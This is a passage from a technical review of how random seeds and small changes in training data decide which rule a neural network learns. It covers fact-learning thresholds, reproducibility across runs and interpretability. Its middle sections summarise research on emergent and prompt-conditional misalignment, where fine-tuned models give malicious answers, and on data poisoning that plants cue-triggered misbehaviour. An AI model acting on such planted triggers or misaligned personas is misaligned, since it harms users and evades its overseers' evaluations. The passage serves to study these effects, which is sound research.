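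The paper describes the changes as discontinuous, but this formula gives a continuous curve with a corner at the threshold. With α = 0.283, the value that Gu and colleagues estimated for their web text, and a threshold at r = 0.30, the formula implies that raising r to 0.33 moves about 10% of the model's capacity from web text to facts. If all the facts fit into that 10%, the model learns none of them at r = 0.30 and all of them at r = 0.33. If they need half of the capacity, the number learned keeps rising until r is about 0.51. The change should therefore look more abrupt when the set of facts is small relative to the model.

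The theory also assumes that training finds the lowest loss the model's capacity allows. It involves no choice between solutions that fit equally well, so implicit bias plays no part in it.

One prediction is that larger models can learn facts that appear less often in the training data, with the required frequency falling as a power of model size. The predicted exponent was 1.283 and the measured one 1.152. Within the published Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models reliably recalled facts about less popular Wikipedia subjects, again roughly following a power law. Ordinary text contains facts at many frequencies, though, so each would cross its threshold at a different point. Gu and colleagues accept that the transition may be much less visible in a mixed collection like Wikipedia.

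The threshold can also apply to general procedures, not only to memorised facts. In one test, a model with 70 million weights had to find the largest of 30 numbers. It reached 60% accuracy on new lists after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, far too few to memorise the possible lists. It learned to do this only when the examples made up more than a certain share of the training data.

Whether a change in training data is small depends on how it is measured. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues added very short entries, each with just a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping all biographical text at 10% of the tokens. When the short entries amounted to a tenth of the original biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts. These entries made up only about 0.9% of all training tokens, but they roughly doubled how often each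 fact appeared.

### Abilities that some seeds learn and others don't

An ability is often called emergent if it is missing in smaller language models and appears suddenly in larger ones. Sceptics say the jump may come from all-or-nothing scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third explanation, in which each training run either learns the ability or doesn't, and the chance of learning it rises gradually as models get larger.

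Because training many language models from scratch would have been too expensive, the researchers started with Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They gave the final attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used 80 seeds for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At 10%, the models fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. Runs of the larger model did not split into two clusters at 10%, but they did at lower shares.

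Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't producing valid choices. The clusters therefore mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that hadn't. Following the format is a much simpler ability than answering exam questions correctly.

The clusters also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. A statistical test at the 10% mixture rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the loss on the training data formed one smooth cluster, so it did not show which models had failed. The 100 BERT copies were similar in this respect.

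Zhao and colleagues traced the same effect across model sizes by training small transformers to add long numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. The most common accuracy jumped sharply at a certain size, while the mean and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could have seen either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seed. The two clusters appeared abruptly, at three layers or two attention heads, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Qin and colleagues also found two clusters in their grammar task, using 80 seeds per mixture.

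In the biography experiments, by contrast, runs with different seeds gave similar results, and individual models had intermediate values. This is probably because biographies contain a huge number of separate facts, and a model can learn some without the others, while an answer format is a single skill. Neither study changed the mixture in small enough steps to locate a switch in an individual run. The MMLU share, for example, doubled from 5% to 10%. The 80 models also shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so their spread may not match that of 80 independent pretraining runs.

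### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known case of fine-tuning on a limited dataset with wide effects is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with 6,000 coding requests, and also found it in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

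At least two rules fit such a training set, a narrow one that gives bad answers only about cars and a broad one that gives bad answers about everything. They differ only on questions outside the training domain, so the choice resembles the one between AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT.

Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure, and it was mild. They also measured an internal feature that responds to text by toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less so. The feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. So the behaviour seems to have a threshold, but part of the internal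 change begins well below it.

The number of bad examples alone does not explain these thresholds. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5% of those examples, or about 295, had nearly the same effect. In the health mixture, about 300 bad examples among 5,700 good ones left the score at zero. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and graders differ, but it suggests that the good examples greatly reduce the broad misalignment.

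Paulo and colleagues also estimated the influence of every example, removed a fifth of the data and retrained with 12 seeds per condition. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55%. A random fifth made little difference. When they ranked the data by influence and trained models on successive tenths, misalignment changed gradually across nearly the whole ranking, so no small group of examples turned it on or off.

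### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

A fine-tuned model can give very few misaligned answers to standard test questions but many more when the prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, usually with three seeds per mixture. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as in the code data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned at a 20% share of insecure code and 25.0% at a 90% share. Some misalignment remained even at a 5% share.

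This finding looks inconsistent with the 75% threshold that Wang and colleagues found for code, but their good examples were also code. When the good examples are conversations, a model can distinguish them from the bad examples by format and learn to misbehave only in the bad examples' format. That would explain the difference, though the two studies also used different graders.

The averages hide differences between questions. On some questions the misalignment rate rose abruptly at a certain share of insecure code, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained models with six seeds at three of the shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Results from a single question can therefore mislead about how the data affect a model as a whole.

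Further training also undoes the effect only partly. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned model's score to 0.1% with just 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code, so the second round of training had not simply restored the original solution.

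Research on data poisoning has found that a nearly constant number of altered documents can train language models of very different sizes to misbehave only after a particular cue. Such a model has gained an extra behaviour rather than switched from one rule to another. The altered documents contain examples of what to do after the cue, so learning the behaviour lowers the training loss, and the model can go on treating all other inputs as before. In a switch between rules, the training data don't determine the answer on inputs where the rules disagree.

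### Whether the broad solution is easier to reach

Training often produces a broad rule even when a narrow one fits the data equally well. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broad solution is much easier for training to reach, and support this with measures of efficiency and stability. Paulo and colleagues report that Soligo's group could also obtain the narrow solution by adding a term to the loss based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Such a term can keep a model's answers outside the training domain close to what they were before fine-tuning.

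This amounts to a claim about implicit bias:

1. The network can represent the narrow solution, since training with the extra term finds it.
2. The ordinary loss contains only examples from the narrow domain, so it does not penalise narrow behaviour.
3. Ordinary training still arrives at the broad solution.
4. The preference must therefore come from the training method and the pretrained weights it starts from.

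If efficiency works here as it did for the circuits Varma and colleagues studied, the broad solution might need smaller weights than the narrow one. The broad solution only has to shift the model towards bad answers, while the narrow one also needs a condition that limits the shift to one subject.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution without changing the loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning schedules, including some that repeatedly raise and lower the step size, which might move training into a different low-loss region. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a clearly better alignment score than the other. The largest such difference shrank as they added test questions, as expected if it were noise. This is consistent with a strong bias towards the broad solution, but changing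 the schedule is a fairly mild intervention, and every run started from the same model.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, instead of training it on written examples of them. Misalignment still spread beyond the training domain, even though a reward is a single number and conveys far less than a written example. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it after pretraining.

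### Objections

A clean narrow solution may not exist. Kaczér and colleagues tested several ways of restricting the effect, including a KL penalty, and Paulo and colleagues report that none fully kept the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one. If the two behaviours can't be completely separated, the first step of the argument holds only approximately.

The "broad" solution may also affect some prompts more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answers were after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation and grouped the prompts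 into bins of up to 20, so predictions for a single prompt are probably less accurate. But the trend appeared at many layers and was almost absent in the original models.

On this view, fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on prompts similar to the training data, and less on prompts that are less similar. This is closer to the smooth behaviour of a predictor with a small L2 norm than to a choice between two rules. It also fits the results on conditional misalignment, where models showed the misaligned behaviour when prompts resembled the training data.

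Li and colleagues also found that misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5% when the same content was presented as code instead of advice. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. So there may be several broad solutions, each dependent on its dataset.

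Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

Researchers also disagree about what changes inside the model. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning amplifies a malicious persona that the model acquired in pretraining. Li and colleagues object that prompting a model to play an evil character doesn't produce the trend with distance that fine-tuning does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can erode the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme answers when playing a role, and their answers varied more between repetitions.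 If so, the model would be gradually losing an ability rather than selecting another rule.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternates harmful and harmless training data. Misalignment rose sharply as soon as the harmful data began and fell soon after the harmless data returned. The paper suggests that both changes may be brittle and superficial.

The training method can also matter, as expected if implicit bias is involved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that compares full fine-tuning with low-rank fine-tuning, which can change each layer only in a limited number of directions. When both methods started from the same 32-billion-weight model and used the same insecure code, low-rank fine-tuning drew on the misaligned persona and full fine-tuning did not. The contrast is not absolute, because blocking the persona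 direction during full fine-tuning at that size still cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Most of the studies above used low-rank fine-tuning or a company's own fine-tuning service, so their results may not apply to fine-tuning in general.

### What a paired pretraining experiment would cost

None of these studies shows whether a small change in pretraining data could make a leading language model learn a different rule. The direct test would be to pretrain such a model on two datasets whose composition differs only by, say, one percentage point, using many random seeds for each.

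Comparing two datasets across many random seeds takes a lot of computing time, even with small models. Gu and colleagues needed 256 hours on an A100, a processor widely used for training, to train one 410-million-weight model on 32 billion tokens. Training twenty seeds on each of two datasets would take about 10,000 hours. If training time grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of tokens, the same experiment with a 6.9-billion-weight model and a trillion tokens would take over five million hours.

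A design that uses less compute starts from one partly trained model and continues training on each of two versions of the data, with many seeds for each. But it would miss any effect of the data on which rule the model learns if that rule was already fixed by that point. Some of the grammar networks changed rules late in training, so the result could also depend on when the two versions of the data diverge.

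## What repeated training runs show about reproducibility

Training runs on the same data can end in different solutions, so comparing two training sets requires many random seeds. Researchers can measure this background variation, and find out which tests reveal it, by repeating training on unchanged data.

### One changed weight

Ordinary repeat runs differ in their starting weights, in the order of the examples and often in tiny rounding errors. To find out how small a difference is enough to separate two runs, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all of these and put back a single difference of known size:

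1. They train a network up to a chosen step.
2. They copy it and slightly change the weights of one copy. They state the size of the change relative to the network's starting weights.
3. They train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random image alterations and exactly repeatable arithmetic.
4. They compare the two finished networks.

Without the change in the second step, the finished networks are identical, so any difference between them must come from that change.

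One measure of the difference is the distance between the two lists of weights, θ and θ′. Another is the loss barrier, which is the highest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixed weights move in a straight line from one network to the other, and the barrier is the largest rise in training loss on the way. If there is no rise, the two networks lie in the same "basin" of low loss. Kwok and colleagues also measured the barrier after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other. Finally, they compared the networks' internal activity just before the output layer, on a scale from 0 degrees (fully similar) to 90 degrees.

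The main experiments used ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, a change 0.01% the size of the starting weights led to a large barrier. Even changing a single weight was enough, though this is a smaller change than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. The same changes had much less effect by step 125 of 25,000, or 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, it took a change of about 10% to produce a barrier.

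A longer warm-up, the initial period in which the step size rises slowly, made training more stable, as did a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barrier for changes made at the very start of training. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

Kwok and colleagues changed the weights either in a random direction or by a fixed amount along the gradient of a fresh batch of training examples. The second kind of change, which they call a batch perturbation, imitates one extra training step. At the start of training, both kinds caused large barriers. Later, random changes caused smaller barriers than changes in the directions that training tends to take.

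Replacing a training example changes the gradient of every batch that contains it. If one of those batches comes up in the first few steps, the runs with the old and new examples will probably diverge, whatever the new example contains. This is an inference, since the experiments changed weights rather than data. If it is right, a network landing in a different basin after a data change is very weak evidence that the content of the change mattered.

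### Pretrained networks are more stable, with exceptions

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, and Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. In one test they trained ResNet-50, a larger image network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. For a fully pretrained network, the barrier was zero to two decimal places even after a 1% change at the start of fine-tuning. The weights of the two copies still moved far apart within one basin, to a final distance of about 39 after a 0.001% change and about 40 after a 1% change.

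More pretraining sometimes made models less stable. For BERT on two language tasks, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning began from the last of three pretraining checkpoints. The language model OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases. Kwok and colleagues suspect that these models had fitted their pretraining data too closely. Lower stability did not necessarily mean worse results. On one of the BERT tasks, the least stable checkpoint reached 91% test accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 84% for the earliest one. The fine-tuning results are averages of only two runs, so small differences between checkpoints could be due to chance.

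The stability theorem of Hardt and colleagues allows the distance between two runs to grow exponentially in the worst case. In the ResNet-20 experiments, neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, so the results do not fit a simple model of chaos in which a tiny gap multiplies by the same factor at every step.

### A different basin need not mean a different rule

Two networks with exactly the same function can have a high barrier between them. Take the XOR network

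h(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and a copy with its two neurons swapped. Halfway between them, each neuron's incoming weights average to zero, so the mixed network outputs 0 for every input. It gets two of the four training examples wrong, and its average squared error is 0.5. Both ends of the path have zero error and compute the same thing, yet the barrier is 0.5.

Two predictors can also give different answers even when there is no loss barrier between them. Suppose a linear predictor fits the training data whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the first feature, and the weights (0, 1) use only the second. Every weighted average of the two also fits, so the barrier is zero, but their predictions differ whenever the two features have different values.

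Kwok and colleagues tested whether the separated networks differ only in the arrangement of their neurons. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers at all, and networks with higher barriers also had less similar internal activity. The researchers conclude that the networks probably differ in function too, but concede that a better reordering method might still reduce the barriers. However, all the ResNet settings reached a test accuracy of 88% to 90%, and none of the measures uses inputs on which two candidate rules disagree. The butterfly effect therefore shows that the final weights are unpredictable, but not whether the learned rule is too.

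In some cases the learned rule could be quite stable. In the three-layer version of the two-feature example, the features' strengths and starting weights together determine which feature the network relies on, so changing one starting weight by 0.1% affects the outcome only if the two features are already almost evenly matched. In other cases, the rule varies with the basin. Juneja and colleagues grouped BERT models by whether paths of low loss connected them, and these groups matched the groups with different out-of-distribution scores.

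### The case that variation is harmless

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that differences between standard runs are mostly noise, which weakens the case for training many networks and keeping the best. He trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

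To test that idea, Jordan split the test set in two. The quarter of runs that did best on one half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their apparent advantage came from the particular test images. He estimates that accuracy would have a standard deviation between runs of 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, compared with 0.149 on the actual test set.

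Jordan also shows why a finite test set has to produce some variation. The argument assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, which means that if 30% of them label certain images as cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. For a task with two classes it goes as follows:

1. Take the images that a share q of runs label as positive. By calibration, a share q of these images really are positive.
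2. A run mislabels a positive image with probability 1 − q and a negative one with probability q. On average it is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q).
3. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability q is q(1 − q), which is half of this error rate.
4. If mistakes on different images are independent between runs, the variances add up. The error on a test set of n images then has a variance of about (average error rate)/(2n).

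For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points in test accuracy between runs. Its predictions closely matched the measured spread across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.996). No way of choosing seeds can remove this variation while the runs stay calibrated and keep the same error rate.

Jordan's argument for harmlessness is compatible with the butterfly effect because it concerns only accuracy, and two networks can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 passes through the data. The altered and unaltered networks gave different answers for 5.14% of test images, almost as many as two networks with entirely different seeds (5.19%). This repeated a result from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*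 (2021), in which Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of one starting weight. They also found a similar spread in performance whether training lasted 50 or 2,000 passes, so longer training does not make the runs agree.

### Where the argument stops working

Jordan says his argument fails in two cases. One is when training is unstable, as with the large version of BERT. The other is when the test images differ systematically from the training images, which is directly relevant to switches.

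One researcher trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy really varied, after removing the noise from the finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on images like the training data. On three collections with different kinds of images, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.26 points and was highest for a collection of sketches. A network's accuracy on one set barely predicted its accuracy on another, except between two collections that both contain many sketches. Testing on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore doesn't identify a network that is better on unfamiliar inputs in general.

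A theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which Jordan cites, offers an explanation. In logistic regression, training provides no information about directions that never occur in the training inputs, so the weights in those directions keep more of their random starting values. Runs with different starting values therefore differ on test inputs that extend in these directions.

A spread of 0.26 points is still tiny compared with that of the 100 BERT copies, which scored between 0% and 66.2% on sentences with subject and object swapped. The tests differ in how well they distinguish the rules a network might have learned. A network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape will give the same answer on many sketches. When a sentence is built so that two rules must give different answers, the rule a network learned determines whether it answers correctly.

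Networks from repeated training runs can differ widely in how well they generalize to new kinds of images. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) trained networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were the same. The researchers took a transformer that had learned to match pictures with captions, fine-tuned it on 6,400 images of black squiggles, and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Over five seeds, the median accuracy on each of these sets was at least 96%. Four of the five networks were close to 100%, but one did substantially worse on all three sets. A convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters did well with three seeds and poorly with two.

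Tartaglini and colleagues report that these runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the examples were grouped into batches. They conclude that the order of the examples determines whether a network finds the general solution. They may be right, but Jordan found that, with long enough training, varying only the starting weights, only the order or only the image alterations produced as much variation as varying all three. Changing the order might therefore matter only because it disturbs training, and any other disturbance might have the same effect. Someone could test this by repeating a failed run with the same order and one slightly altered weight. If the repeats usually failed too, the order would be responsible. The new output layer could also add randomness if its starting weights varied.

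Five seeds are also too few to establish the size of the effect. If one run in five fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is 0.5% to 72%.

### Underspecification and predictive multiplicity

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that score equally well on inputs like the training data but behave differently on others. One example is a procedure that can return either AGREE-SUBJECT or AGREE-RECENT. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the term standard in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

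Predictive multiplicity is a related idea that applies even to familiar inputs. According to *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), a problem has this property if some classifier has an error rate within a small tolerance of the best classifier's but disagrees with it on at least one case. The "discrepancy" is the largest share of cases on which any classifier within the tolerance disagrees with the best one. This share can exceed the tolerance. For a yes-or-no decision, if the best classifier has an error rate of 5% and another has 6%, they could make their mistakes on entirely different cases and so disagree on 11% of cases.

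*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes classifiers that make conflicting predictions from those that agree on all the training data but differ in how much they rely on each input. Two models can also make the same yes-or-no predictions but estimate different risks for the same person, such as 9.3% and 40.0% in an illustration from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022).

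Repeated training runs measure only part of predictive multiplicity, which covers every classifier of the chosen type with a low enough error rate, including ones that training would never find. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* uses an exact search to count these classifiers. Runs with different seeds sample only the solutions that one training procedure reaches, in proportion to how often it reaches them. To study how a small data change switches what a network learns, we need this sample, because the change may alter those proportions while leaving the set of possible classifiers almost the same.

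### Variation from hardware and software

Fixing the seed does not always make two runs identical. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run.

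Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, separated this noise from the random choices that the seed controls. They trained networks with both sources active, with only one, and with neither, using ten networks for most combinations. The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy, in percentage points, on one type of processor.

| Network and data | Both sources | Seed only | Hardware and software only |
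| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

So rounding alone can produce about as much variation as the seed. With so few networks per cell, the differences within a row are rough, and they don't show why one source alone sometimes gives a larger figure than both together. Rounding had a somewhat smaller effect than the seed on the number of test images where two networks disagree, but the effect was still substantial.

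Accuracy on single classes varied much more between runs than overall accuracy did. In a set of celebrity photographs, the results varied most for men and for older people. Both groups had few positive examples of the label in question. Men with the label made up only 0.8% of the photographs, compared with 14.1% for women with the label. We would expect this if the data constrain a network less where examples are scarce.

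Software settings can force a fixed order of operations, but this slows training by an amount that depends on the network and the processor. Zhuang and colleagues measured increases in training time of up to 746%. Exact repeatability is useful for finding errors and for experiments like the one with copied networks. It doesn't replace training with many seeds, because a repeatable run is still only one sample of the possible results.

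### Repeated pretraining of language models

Few groups can afford to pretrain a language model more than once. Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights each but did not make them public. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the widest public collection of repeated runs for models that generate text. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size and 154 saved checkpoints per run.

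In this collection, the seed also changes the training sequences. The software shuffles the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so it cuts and combines the same text differently for each seed.

Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was consistent between seeds, but individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 after some 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then settled at about 0.5. With four equally likely options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. Simple classifiers could extract similar amounts of linguistic information from the models' internal activity across seeds.

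Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million weights, stood out from the rest. They were the only runs whose loss spiked suddenly during training, so they look more like accidents of training than a second solution. It is still unclear whether the runs learned the same rules, because the standard tests do not distinguish between candidate rules, and on several of them all the models did no better than chance. The checkpoints are public, so other researchers could apply a test that distinguishes between the rules.

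*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) also finds that agreement between seeds rises and falls during training. It compares the probabilities that models assign to each next token. After a short initial phase, the models quickly become more alike, then quickly less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models complete the last phase faster, and small ones never do. Frequent words and grammatical words such as *the* converge more reliably than rare words and words with more content. The remaining disagreement is therefore greatest where the training text has the fewest examples, as with the celebrity photographs.

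As with image networks, a single source of randomness produces nearly as much variation as several combined. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

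Repeated runs remain rare in research on pretraining data. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text, but most of its results come from single runs, and it tests different random seeds only on its smallest model, which has 400 million weights. Five seeds per corpus were enough to show a difference at that size, because the lowest score with one corpus was above the highest with the other. If the corpora were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 252 cases.

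*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models with 3 billion weights that begin training on artificial data with models that see only ordinary text. Over three seeds, the effect on the grammar score ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested that artificial data either helps or hurts. The scores of the models without artificial data differed among themselves by 1.6 points. In every category of downstream tasks, which test how well a model applies what it has learned, the effect had the same direction in all three seeds. Verbatim retrieval of text improved in two seeds and got slightly worse in the third.

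### How many seeds a bimodal outcome needs

Five seeds can be plenty when every run shifts by a similar amount. They are far too few for detecting a solution that only some runs reach. If a share p of runs reach it, the chance that n seeds all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10% and five seeds, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To see it at least once with a probability of 95%, n must be at least

log(0.05)/log(1 − p).

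| Share of runs that reach the other solution | Chance that five seeds miss it | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five training runs that all follow one rule are weak evidence that nearly all runs would. Even if 45% of runs followed a different rule, there would be a 5% chance that none of the five did.

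Showing that a data change alters the share takes more runs again. Let p₁ be the share before the change and p₂ the share after it. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

runs. A rise from 10% to 20% therefore takes about 200 runs per condition. A rise from 10% to 30% takes about 60, and one from 10% to 50% about 20.

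A nearly complete switch takes far fewer training runs to detect. If the share of runs that learn a given behavior goes from 5% to 95%, five seeds per condition give a significant result about 91% of the time (with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). Small experiments will therefore usually detect nearly complete switches, but they often miss partial ones and can't show that a data change has no effect.

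The grammar experiments used 50 seeds per mixture, a large number by the field's standards. But if an outcome appears in 10% of runs with one mixture, 50 runs per mixture are only enough to reliably detect a rise to about a third. Confirming a fall from 55% to 45%, which could reverse the median, would take about 390 runs per mixture.

Using the same seeds in both conditions might reduce the number of runs needed, but only if the seed largely determines the rule. A control that takes little compute can test this by training a second network for each seed on the unchanged data, with one starting weight slightly altered. The share of pairs that learn different rules is the background rate, and changing the data must produce a higher share to count as evidence of an effect. If the outcomes are split evenly and the altered weight acts like a new seed, about half of the pairs will differ. If hardly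 any differ, the two conditions can be compared seed by seed, which takes far fewer runs.

### What to report

Several of the studies above would be easier to interpret, or to repeat, if reports of training experiments routinely included the following:

- **The exact data.** A name and a size are not enough when 500 sentences can affect the outcome. The PolyPythias release includes the tokenised and shuffled text for each seed, so others can reproduce what each model saw and in which order. The processor and software versions belong here too.
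- **Every seed.** This includes failed and unstable runs, with the reason for any exclusion. Readers can judge the two clusters in the grammar experiments only because Qin and colleagues described how they sorted out the unstable runs.
- **All the individual results.** If four networks score 97% and one scores 60%, the mean is 89.6%, a score that none of them had, and the median is 97%, which hides the failure. Tartaglini and colleagues give medians in their main table, but they also mention the split in a footnote and plot every seed in an appendix.
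- **A test that separates the rules.** More seeds can't make up for a test on which every rule scores the same. It is best to choose the test before looking at the results, since among many unfamiliar test sets some will differ between two groups of runs by chance.

When several networks are trained from different seeds, picking the one with the highest ordinary test score gains almost nothing in standard image training, as Jordan's split test set shows. It also can't favour one learned rule over another if both score equally well. Picking by a test on which the rules score differently can work, but the chosen network then has to be tested again on new inputs, because its first score is partly luck.

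## What a switch of solution does to interpretations of a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internals of a trained network to work out how it produces its answers. They usually study only one network or a handful. If a different seed or a few hundred different training examples could have led the network to learn another rule, whether that undermines their conclusions depends on exactly what they claim.

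### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a researcher examines a network trained on the ambiguous agreement sentences and finds that it follows AGREE-SUBJECT. There are at least three conclusions to draw from this:

- This network follows AGREE-SUBJECT.
- Networks trained on sentences like these learn AGREE-SUBJECT.
- In these sentences, or in English generally, verbs agree with their subjects and not with the nearest noun.

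The claim about this one network stays true even if another training set would have produced a different solution, because that doesn't change the network itself. But the claim applies only until someone retrains the network, even on nearly the same data.

In the question-formation experiments with 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs followed the hierarchical rule and others the linear one. An accurate claim about networks trained on such data would therefore give the share of seeds that learn each rule and the range of mixtures over which that share holds. Examining a single network, however thoroughly, can't establish either.

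The claim about the data or the language is the weakest. The training sentences fit both rules, so which rule the network learns depends on the training method and the seed. Verbs in English do agree with their subjects, but a network that had learned AGREE-RECENT from the same sentences would have supported the opposite conclusion. Likewise, anyone who took the final weights in the three-layer version of the two-feature example as a measure of importance would conclude that the slightly weaker feature hardly matters, although it predicts the answer perfectly by itself. Such errors are a serious risk when scientists train a network in order to study what the data describe, for example to find out which measurements predict a disease.

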